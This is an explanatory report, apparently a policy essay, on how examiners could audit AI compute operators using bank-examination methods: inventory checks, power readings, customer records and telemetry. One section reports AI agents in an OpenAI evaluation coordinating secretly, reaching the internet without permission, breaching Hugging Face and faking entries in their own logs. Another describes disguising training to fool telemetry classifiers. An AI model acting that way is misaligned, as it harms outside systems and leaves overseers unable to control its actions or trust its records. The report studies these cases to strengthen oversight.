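The examiner checks that the operator's machines exist by picking serial numbers from its list and finding the matching machines. If the examiner finds all of 299 randomly chosen servers, the sampling formula that bank examiners use gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the listed servers are missing.

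Sampling suits this test because a few missing machines do little harm. One percent of the invented inventory is 100 accelerators, which could do at most about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP in thirty days, far less than training a leading model requires. Small shortfalls at many sites are the danger. Fifty such operators could each lose 100 accelerators and pass inspection, leaving 5,000 missing in total. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest group that could take part in a large training run spread over several locations.

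Examiners may not need to sample. At one minute per server, two people could check all 1,250 in less than two working days.

How much the check proves depends on what the examiner reads. A sticker on the front of the server is weak evidence because anyone could have put it there. Turning the server on and having its management software list the chips inside would expose a copied case without the chips. Software can report false numbers, however, so the best evidence is a reply that the chip signs with its own secret key, a technique called attestation. The examiner, not the operator, should choose the server and type the command.

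### The dummy servers

A current criminal case shows how an inspection can go wrong. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a license. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed that it would use them itself. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

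The buyer was supposed to be storing the servers. When the manufacturer's compliance team arranged an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse. The auditor was not there, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China chip war*. One of the defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly sent photos and videos of the replicas while the auditor enjoyed entertainment the buyer had paid for.

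The Commerce Department later made an end-use check, in which an official visits to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Prosecutors say that Sun and a broker prepared some of the same dummies for it, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025 and reports that Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer. TechRadar reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had by then told the manufacturer that its buyer was diverting servers, and that the buyer's shipments were put on hold after the second check.

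Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the third, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Liaw co-founded the server maker Super Micro, which press reports identify as the manufacturer. The company is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. The details of the staging come from prosecutors and have not been tested at trial.

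If that account is right, the August audit did not test whether the servers existed. The person being audited chose what to photograph, and the auditor had accepted a benefit from the buyer. The Commerce inspection did take place on site, but reading serial numbers off boxes checks only the labels. An inspector who opened a few boxes of her own choice, plugged in the servers and ran a short calculation would have found the replicas within an hour.

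The alleged scheme also relied on the servers being in storage. Thousands of dummies in a working data center would have left it nearly silent and cool, with far too small an electricity bill. Nobody expects a warehouse to use much power, so an examiner told that machines are in storage should test more of them than if they were running.

### Checking location between visits

An inspection shows where machines are on one day. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to cover the time between inspections. Inspectors could leave security cameras to check that the counted chips stay in the building, which needs no new technology but requires access. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location.

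A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signed message from a server whose position is known. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds has made a round trip of at most 1,000 km, and the chip is at most 500 km away. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the operator says that its chips are across the border in Malaysia. China is about 2,000 km from Singapore at the nearest point, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A reply in 5 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in China, but a reply in 60 milliseconds is inconclusive, because a slow network could cause the same delay.

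The method's weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for example by putting a small computer near the server in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. They think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method. It also works only for chips that are switched on and connected to a network.

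Some of this is moving into practice. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in certain shipments of AI servers. Such a device shows where the box or server went, but a smuggler who finds it can throw it away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's country from the delay in its replies. Customers would choose whether to install it, so it would help honest operators prove where their chips are but would not catch anyone who declined. Some members of Congress want to require location tracking in advanced chips. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that industry leaders doubt such measures would fully stop smuggling.

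### Are there other machines?

Completeness is harder to test because the examiner is looking for machines that the operator has not listed. Inside a building, she can reverse the existence test by picking a server from the floor and looking for its number on the list. If she walks every row and opens every locked room, she can be fairly sure that the list for that building is complete. It is harder to find unlisted machines in a building she has never heard of.

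Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to track chips rather than search for secret data centers. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and as developers get better at training one model across several places, a large project may not need a large building. Very few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors can record them at the factory or the first sale and then account for each one. This works only if smuggling is rare, and it provides little information about chips sold before recording began.

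At an ordinary operator, the examiner can do a smaller version of the same thing by checking that the changes since the last report add up:

opening count + received − sold − scrapped = closing count

Suppose the invented operator had 9,000 accelerators in January, received 1,400, sold 250 and scrapped 150, which leaves the 10,000 it declares. Sellers can confirm the 1,400 and their serial numbers, and the buyer can confirm the 250. *High performance computers*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, also requires exporters to file reports after they ship certain powerful computers to a specified group of countries. For some shipments, then, officials already have a list that the operator did not write.

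The count of 150 scrapped accelerators is the easiest figure to fake, because nobody expects to find scrapped machines on site. The examiner should ask for the maker's warranty records or a receipt from the recycler. Jacobs reports that Nvidia says diverted servers get no official support or software updates. If that is true, a listed machine that no longer requests updates is a good one to inspect.

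These checks fail if the operator bought machines second-hand or through a company it does not admit to owning. Satellite images can help a little, because they show new buildings, substations and cooling equipment, from which an analyst can roughly estimate how much power a site could use. They do not show whether the halls hold accelerators, ordinary servers or nothing.

A complete count matters more when a legal limit depends on it. Under the 2025 guidelines, certain companies from allied countries could keep no more than 7% of their total AI computing power in any one country outside a list of close allies. A company that declared 100,000 identical accelerators, including 7,000 in such a country, would appear to be exactly at the limit. If it had another 500 undeclared accelerators there, its true share would be 7,500 out of 100,500, or about 7.5%, and the breach would not appear in its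 report.

### Comparing the electricity with the list

An examiner can use a site's power consumption to check whether the operator has declared all its machines, without relying on purchase records. An H200 draws up to about 700 watts. Adding its share of the power for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling might bring the total to 1.4 kilowatts (kW) at full load. Ten thousand H200s would then account for 14 MW of the site's load.

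Suppose the utility's meter shows a steady 20 MW. The operator has to explain the 6 MW not yet accounted for, which could power about 4,300 more accelerators. Running at full speed for thirty days, they could perform at most about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The operator may have an innocent explanation. The building may also house ordinary servers, or the cooling may be inefficient, or a tenant may be running its own equipment in another hall. The estimate of 1.4 kW may also be wrong, and the result is very sensitive to it:

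| Power per accelerator, all included | Explained by 10,000 accelerators | Left to explain | Equivalent in accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 kW | 12 MW | 8 MW | about 6,700 |
| 1.4 kW | 14 MW | 6 MW | about 4,300 |
| 1.6 kW | 16 MW | 4 MW | 2,500 |
| 2.0 kW | 20 MW | 0 | 0 |

An error of 0.2 kW per accelerator changes the estimated count by roughly 2,000 machines. The examiner should therefore measure the power draw herself, by having the operator run one row of racks at full load and reading the meter for that row. Separate meters for the cooling and for each hall would narrow the gap further. If most of the missing 6 MW goes to one hall that the operator describes as office space, she should inspect that hall.

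The declared machines can use at most 14 MW, so any power above that must be going to something else. A lower reading doesn't establish whether machines are missing, because idle accelerators use far less power than busy ones. If the meter shows 9 MW, all 10,000 machines may be there and lightly used, or about 6,400 may be running at full load while the rest are in another country.

An examiner can use electricity readings to find that an operator's list of accelerators is probably incomplete, but even a reading of exactly 14 MW cannot confirm that the list is complete. The operator could be running 3,000 undeclared accelerators in place of 3,000 declared ones that it has switched off. It might also have generators or solar panels that the utility does not meter.

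The examiner needs hourly power readings because a monthly bill gives only a total. At a steady 14 MW, the invented site would use 10,080 megawatt-hours in thirty days. It would use the same amount if it ran at 20 MW for fifteen days and at 8 MW for the other fifteen. She can learn more from a few hours at 20 MW than from a monthly bill that looks right. Readings taken more often than hourly can also help show what kind of work the machines are doing, but the inventory check does not need them.

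The European Union already collects some of these figures, though for environmental reasons. Since 2024, its Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, enough for a few hundred accelerators, to report to a European database. They report floor area, installed power, yearly energy and water use, waste heat and a general measure of server capacity. They do not have to list accelerators or serial numbers, and yearly totals are even less informative than monthly ones. Still, an examiner could compare the installed power an operator reported to the database with the figure it gave her. Malaysia plans to require declarations of both AI chip imports and power use, which would let one government compare chip numbers with power use.

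### Who owns and controls the machines

The hypothetical operator owns 6,000 of its accelerators and leases 4,000. In more complicated arrangements, a data-center company rents out only space, power and cooling, and its customers bring their own servers. The company that runs the building may know little about the machines in it, and the company that owns them may have no staff there. The machines will go unreported if each company assumes the other will report them, and they will be counted twice if both do.

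A regulator could ask for two lists of accelerators and match them by serial number. The operator of each building would list every accelerator in it, no matter who owns it, and each owner would list all its accelerators, wherever they are. A machine that appears on only one list would need investigating, as would an unmatched entry in a bank's books. Two companies could still agree to leave out the same machines, but a single company can falsify a single list by itself.

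Lenders have their own reasons to check an operator's chips. Many operators borrow against their chips, and an operator that pledges the same chips to two lenders is defrauding at least one of them. A lender that sends someone to read serial numbers does part of the examiner's existence test at its own expense. It has no similar reason to look for undeclared machines, which secure no loan, or to check what the machines run, as long as the loan is repaid.

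The validated end-user guidelines also require the operator to report shareholdings and loans from companies headquartered in Macau or the restricted countries, except for very small stakes in companies listed on allied stock exchanges. US officials assess whether foreign owners could influence the operator's management. They can check much of this from share registers and loan agreements without visiting a data center.

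Legal ownership doesn't always show who will use the machines, however. In the dummy-server case, the Southeast Asian company did order and buy the servers. Prosecutors say the lie was about who would use them, and that the defendants and the company's executives prepared false documents to support it. An examiner who read only the purchase orders would have found nothing wrong.

An examiner would learn more from three questions than from counting the machines: who can authorize a truck to take servers away, who pays for the electricity, and who holds the administrator passwords. Operators keep records of all three, and she can check them on site by reading the gate log or watching an administrator sign in. The passwords matter most for the risk of harmful use, because someone who holds them can run the machines from another country without moving them.

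## Examining the operator's customer records and controls

An examiner can learn how much computing an operator could sell by counting its accelerators, but to learn who buys it she needs the operator's contracts, invoices and login histories. She can read these without opening a customer's code or data. They are less useful than a loan file. A bank compiles a loan file to judge whether the borrower will repay, which is also what the bank examiner wants to know, but an operator keeps customer records to send bills and fix faults.

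### What the operator keeps

Suppose the invented operator rents 2,048 of its 10,000 H200s for 90 days to a company that says it develops drugs. The customer's file might contain the following.

| Record | What an examiner can learn | What she cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership papers | Which legal entity signed, and whom it names as owners | Whether the named owners are the real ones |
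| Contract and statement of purpose | What the customer promised to do and not to do | Whether it kept the promise |
| Hardware order | How many chips, of what type, how linked, for how long | Which program ran on them |
| Invoices and payments | Chip-hours, storage, outgoing traffic, and who paid | What the hours produced |
| Network and login records | Where administrators signed in, how much data moved, and to which addresses | What the data contained |
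| Support tickets | Which faults the customer reported, and sometimes which software it uses | Anything the customer fixed by itself |

The invoice is the most reliable of these records because both sides check it. It would show 2,048 chips running 24 hours a day for 90 days, or about 4.4 million chip-hours. That is enough for at most 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. The examiner can therefore tell how much computing the customer could have done but not what it was for, since a company simulating how proteins fold could get the same invoice.

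An examiner cannot trace chip-hours like the money from a loan, because the customer uses them up inside the data center. Support tickets are sometimes the nearest substitute for a money trail. An engineer who helps a customer restart a failed job may see error messages that include the name of the software or even the model, so an examiner should read the tickets and talk to the engineers.

Cloud companies themselves would like to know more about their customers' work. *Workload Intelligence* (2024) describes cloud workloads as "essentially opaque" to the companies that host them. Customers choose a type of machine but rarely tell the operator how much delay or downtime they can tolerate. The operator could use that information to cut costs and pass on some of the savings. The paper proposes a channel through which customers and the platform could exchange such hints. A regulator could use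 a similar channel to collect declarations of purpose, but the operator would still have to rely on the customer's word.

### Resellers, shell companies and split accounts

Identity papers show that a legal entity exists and that somebody signed for it. A US bank may usually rely on what a company says about its owners unless the bank has reason to doubt it. Five partners with 20% each would not appear as owners because each falls below the 25% threshold. Egan and Heim add that an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself, for example to copy itself, a possibility that banking rules did not anticipate. They want operators to confirm that every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

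Resellers are a simpler reason an operator may not know who uses its chips. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Shenzhen University in China had paid about $28,000 through an intermediary for access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's records might well have named only the intermediary. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, which argues for mandatory customer checks, points out that the reporters found the purchase in Chinese procurement documents. The sale was legal at the time and far too small to train a leading model. If an operator wants to know who uses its chips, it has to require resellers to pass on their customers' names, and an examiner has to check some of those names with the resellers.

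A developer can also split a training run among accounts or operators, as bank customers split transactions. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the banking term for this, "structuring", and propose a way to add the pieces back together from records that operators mostly keep already:

1. For each job, the operator calculates the most FLOP that the rented chips could have done, their combined speed, and the speed of the links between servers. If any of these exceeds a limit, it marks the job as possible training. The limit on FLOP is deliberately low. If the law applied at 10^26 FLOP, theirs would be about 10^24, to catch the pieces of a larger run.
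2. For each customer, it adds up the marked jobs that ran one after another, since a developer can pause training, save the half-trained model and continue elsewhere. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
3. It refers the customer for inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach the threshold in less than three or four years.

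The speed test in the last step is important because a developer in a hurry can't evade it by splitting a run into consecutive pieces. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three years (about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds) requires about 10^18 FLOP per second, the maximum speed of roughly 1,050 H100s, and such a developer needs far more than that at every stage. The test would also flag any customer that rents a thousand or so H100s for ordinary business. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be able to afford leading models, but far more companies can afford a thousand chips, and an inspector would have to look into each of them.

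As described, the method adds up each customer's jobs separately. Suppose fifty shell companies each rent 900 H100s for 100 days. Each stays just below the speed limit and could perform at most 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so none is referred for inspection. Together they could perform 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. The companies would have to exchange data to train one model, and operators can see how much data passes between accounts. But to detect the link, someone would have to compare traffic between customers who appear unrelated and use different operators.

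Seferis and Fist therefore assume operators pool their reports, either directly or through a central body. They suggest replacing customers' names with codes to protect privacy, which works only if every operator uses the same code for the same company. They also assume fewer than ten operators can host a leading training run. Many more could host 900 chips. They say pooling is technically easy and the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

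It is uncertain whether fifty scattered clusters could train a leading model. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that used four servers of eight H100s each to train models of up to a billion parameters. These experiments needed about 500 times less communication than ordinary training, but they argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a visible trace at the size of the leading models. Their method fails if the clusters need to exchange almost no data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists easier structuring among the consequences of training across several sites. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also objects that adding up the pieces is useless if a tenant can make training look like something else to each operator.

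### Microsoft's review of a military customer

In 2025 Microsoft investigated how the Israel Ministry of Defense was using its cloud and decided not to look at the ministry's data. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It also said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud supplied by other companies.

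On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from broad surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit such use. The company opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the reviewers had read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but none of the customer's content. They had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including that Israel's defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions concerned.

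The two reviews used similar kinds of records but reached different results. They also differed in scope and staff, which makes the comparison imperfect, but the newspaper's reporting seems to explain much of the difference in results. Microsoft said the article contained "additional and precise allegations", and Smith credited the reporters with information from outside sources that Microsoft could not access. Someone who knows that a certain unit may be storing phone calls in the Netherlands can look up the storage bills for that country. Without that lead, a large storage bill from a defense ministry would hardly have seemed suspicious.

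The records did not show what the unit had stored, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticizes the final report because nobody examined the data. Microsoft could still act because it was enforcing a contract. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* explains that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, which put the burden of proof on the customer. A government would probably need stronger evidence than a bill and a news report to fine the customer.

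The data was probably gone by the time Microsoft acted. The unit appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to the Guardian report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources told the newspaper the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. An examiner would need the power to order an operator to preserve records at once, and a way to warn the operator a customer moves to next.

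Microsoft's later changes concern its controls more than its records. It is strengthening the reviews it does before signing national security contracts, and it has given employees a way to report misuse anonymously. It is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. An engineer with a clearance may know what a military customer is doing but be legally unable to tell their employer.

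### What OpenAI missed, and what outsiders reconstructed

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the opposite case. OpenAI was running its own models on its own evaluation, so it had access to the instructions, the actions and the agents' written reasoning, but it did not connect the warning signs in time.

In late May 2026 an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI says in its technical report that the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. After an outage, another alert on 5 July led responders to evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident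 and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading the response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realized it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

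An examiner who sampled OpenAI's alerts in early July could have found the one from 27 June, with a note that staff had investigated it and let the evaluation continue. The procedure would have appeared to work. She would have seen a problem only if she had questioned the decision or known what the other team had seen in May. When she tests alerts, she should therefore also ask whether people elsewhere in the company knew something relevant, and whether anybody was responsible for combining the information.

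OpenAI later let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spend six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators worked out who had coordinated whom, when activity peaked, and why the agents were interested in Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation would score them. Invoices and login records could not have supported that conclusion, which came from the agents' reasoning. That reasoning is customer content when the developer rents its machines from another company.

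METR's work also shows how an examiner can test whether a set of logs is complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators objected that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them another 1,196, selected by a simpler search. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript that had produced each one, much as an examiner might pick a server from the floor and look for its number on the operator's list. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Even if all 100 had matched, a sample of that size could rule out only gaps of more than about 3%.

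The logs were not fully trustworthy either. The agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to the system that stored the messages, and OpenAI did not copy them until the next day. A bank examiner has to consider whether managers altered the books, and here an examiner would also have to consider whether the agents that generated the records had altered them.

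Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two datasets, and METR expects there were other errors it didn't catch. METR took no payment, but the work used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

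The investigators also lacked an examiner's independence. OpenAI invited them, set the dates they could investigate, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and that the report flags any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But it also says that, when making decisions about drafting and redaction, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. An examiner with a legal right of entry would not have to consider that risk. Six days would also be too short for a full investigation, including what in the training caused the behavior. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that this could take weeks or months.

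Outsiders found the problem first in all three cases. Journalists found it in the Shenzhen University and Microsoft cases, and the victim found it in the Hugging Face case. These cases may make operators look worse at detecting misuse than they are, because the public rarely hears about misuse that a company finds and stops itself. Still, an examiner would benefit from talking to reporters, victims and former employees as well as reading the operator's files.

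### How examiners test for money laundering

Bank examiners cannot know what every customer is doing, so they review the bank's controls. US law requires each bank to run an anti-money-laundering program with internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent testing and checks on customers. Examiners review this program at each full examination, starting with the bank's own assessment of its risks and the latest independent test to help them decide where to look.

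Examiners then test a sample of accounts, with more from riskier customers, to check that the bank identified the owners and knew what business to expect. They follow selected alerts from the bank's monitoring software to see what the staff did about each one. They read cases that the bank closed without telling the authorities. They also check that the bank's reports of suspicious activity were accurate and on time, normally within 30 days of detecting the facts.

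Under the banking agencies' shared manual, examiners should judge how a bank decides whether to report suspicious activity rather than argue over individual decisions. If the bank followed a reasonable process and decided not to report, examiners should not criticize it unless the failure to report was significant or in bad faith. Their final opinion is about the bank's program and does not certify that none of its customers is a criminal.

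An examiner could do most of this at a data center. At the invented operator, no more than ten customers can rent 1,000 accelerators each at the same time, so she could read every large customer's file. She would sample the small accounts, looking for signs that several of them belong together, such as the same payment card, the same administrator signing in, or heavy traffic between them. She could also check that the operator had vetted every customer in its billing system, since the compliance department's list would leave out any customers nobody had checked. And she could apply to rent chips for a made-up company with implausible papers and see whether the sales staff accepted it.

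This kind of examination suits the risk of harmful use better than a balance sheet does, since an examiner can find fault before anyone has lost money. A US bank without an adequate anti-money-laundering program is breaking the law even if no one has ever laundered money through the bank, and its regulator must order it to fix the program. A bank also doesn't need to know a customer's secrets to notice that a small bakery has started depositing $200,000 a week. Heim and colleagues point to airlines as another precedent, since governments make them check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some people.

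Banks have also partly solved the problem of customers who use several institutions. All US banks send their reports to one Treasury bureau, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which can connect one person's accounts at different banks. Federal law also protects banks from liability when they share information with one another about suspected laundering. US compute operators have no such central bureau and, according to CNAS (2026), no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them.

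Examinations of this kind are best at finding gaps in a compliance program. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges including conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors said its software had failed to monitor about 92% of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, over more than six years. They also said three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. An examiner can find such a gap by comparing the types of transactions the bank handles with the types its software checks. OpenAI had a similar gap, because it ran evaluations without safeguards that protected its public products. An examiner at a compute operator should ask which clusters and customers the monitoring leaves out, and whether it covers the operator's own staff.

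A launderer with a real restaurant, honest papers and believable takings can pass every check in a sound program. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities probably seized or froze about 0.2% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. The estimate is old and rough, and it reflects the work of police and courts as well as banks, but it gives little reason to think that customer checks stop most laundering.

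A compute operator's program would have the same weakness, and one missed training run could do far more harm than one missed launderer. An examiner would also have fewer past failures from which to judge whether the checks worked. Prosecutors convict launderers every year, and investigators can then see which banks missed the signs, but serious misuse of rented computing power is so far rare, or rarely comes to light.

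### Bank regulators already examine cloud companies

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes cloud computing as a $600 billion market that is "unregulated and underanalyzed". "Unregulated" is a little too strong, because financial regulators already have the power to examine the largest cloud companies in order to protect banks from failures at their suppliers.

In the United States, under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, a bank's regulator may examine certain work that the bank pays another company to do, such as bookkeeping or data processing, as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Regulators use this power to examine technology companies jointly. They grade each company from 1 to 5, based on its auditing, its management, how it develops and buys systems, and how it delivers and supports its services.

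The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that April. The newspaper's sources said Amazon was wary. An employee accompanied the examiners, who could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away. A legal right to enter a building evidently does not determine how much an examiner can see there.

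The same summer, Capital One disclosed that a hacker had obtained the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from its storage on Amazon's cloud. In 2020 the OCC fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks before it moved to the cloud, but did not fine Amazon. The OCC treated Capital One as responsible for what it ran and how it set up its systems, and could already demand its records because it was a bank.

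The EU went further with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025 the three European financial supervisory authorities named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One authority leads the oversight of each company. The lead authority can demand documents, interview staff, inspect premises, and impose daily fines for up to six months on a company that refuses to cooperate. It assesses security, physical protection, continuity plans, governance, incident reporting, and how easily a bank could move its data elsewhere. It can recommend changes but can't impose them directly. If a company ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

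Britain has similar rules for "critical third parties", which took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply only to companies that the Treasury designates. A designated company must test how it would cope with severe disruption, assess itself every year, and report serious incidents to the regulators. In October 2025 an outage at Amazon's cloud disrupted several British banks. The following January, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had still not designated any companies.

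None of these regimes requires examiners to find out what a cloud company's other customers are running. An inspection under the European act covers the systems and data that the company uses to serve financial firms, so it doesn't cover a laboratory training a model in the next data hall. Even for a bank's own work, supervisors mostly examine the cloud company's controls and ask the bank about the rest. An examiner concerned with theft or outages could reuse their tests of locks, backups and staff access with little change, but would need a new law to ask who rents the machines and for what.

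## What power and telemetry readings reveal about the work

The invented operator's invoice for 4.4 million chip-hours would look the same whether its customer had trained a model or simulated proteins, but the chips' power use would probably differ. A chip's power draw changes from moment to moment depending on what it is calculating, so someone who records it can learn something about a job without reading the customer's code or data.

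An examiner would want to know what kind of work ran (training, inference or something unrelated to AI) and how many operations it took. Power readings are much better evidence of the kind of work than of the amount. Researchers published experiments on both in 2026, nearly all on single chips, single servers or simulated data centers.

### Why training and inference draw power differently

At each step of inference, the chips run text through the model's layers once, a calculation called the forward pass. In training, they repeatedly follow the forward pass with a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the model's errors, and an optimizer update, which changes the parameters. Rahman and Tajdari explain in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a given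 amount of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on it. An operator can spread that energy use over time or train less, but it can't train the model without the backward pass.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) write in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimizer update makes training stand out most. They think memory speed limits this phase, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power dips briefly.

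Large training runs also make a cluster's power draw rise and fall about once a second, because thousands of chips work on the same model in step. Each chip does its share of the calculation, then all of them exchange results before the next step, drawing less power during the exchange. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use published figures in which the computing phase fills 55% to 80% of each cycle and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. If all 10,000 of the invented operator's H200s were training one model, they would draw about 7 MW at full load and about 2 MW less during each exchange.

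Inference for many users doesn't have the regular load pattern of training, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software regroups them at every step. The average load is a poor way to tell the two apart, because reading a long prompt can work a chip about as hard as training does. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training setups on one type of chip and measured how much arithmetic each did for every byte it fetched from memory. By that measure, 101 of them looked like training. To distinguish them, an examiner needs to see how the load changes over time.

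### What the chips report about themselves

Chips constantly report telemetry, such as their power use, temperature and memory use, and reading it doesn't slow the job down. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such figures once a second from nine models of Nvidia chip. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred simple decision trees, to separate training from everything else.

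The program classified 98.2% of 30-second stretches correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training stretches and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time.

Those figures include disguised training, but mostly disguises of a type that the program had already been fitted to. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 types over five rounds and refitted the program after each round. A program fitted only to ordinary work did badly and misclassified one disguise every time. To imitate an examiner facing a new disguise, they also left out one type at a time, fitted the program to the others, and tested it on the missing type. The program was then right 95.2% of the time on average, not counting disguises they had designed with inside knowledge of it. For five of the 20 types it was right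 less than 90% of the time. The worst result was 43%, against a disguise built by someone who could inspect an earlier version of the program. An examiner would therefore have to keep her program secret and refit it often.

Training that ran on several chips at once was much harder to hide, and the program caught at least 99.6% of it under every disguise. That is encouraging, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips. But Rahman and Tajdari tested only single servers with up to eight chips, not clusters of servers.

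Telemetry is more useful for examining a customer than for examining whoever runs the machines. A customer who rents chips controls its own software but not the machine underneath, so the operator can collect readings without the customer's help, though this may not hold if the customer uses confidential computing. When the suspect is the operator itself, or a laboratory training on its own machines, the readings reach the examiner through software the suspect controls. The suspect could invent the figures or replay readings from an innocent job. A bank examiner who doubts a Call Report can check the loan files, but here the examiner would have only the reported readings.

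Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold against a dishonest operator only if the chips protect the readings. The examiner would need a tamper-resistant way to read the data, a signature on each reading, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring program. Gargiulo and Kulp describe such protections as a subject for research, not something an examiner could use today.

### What a 3% error rate means in practice

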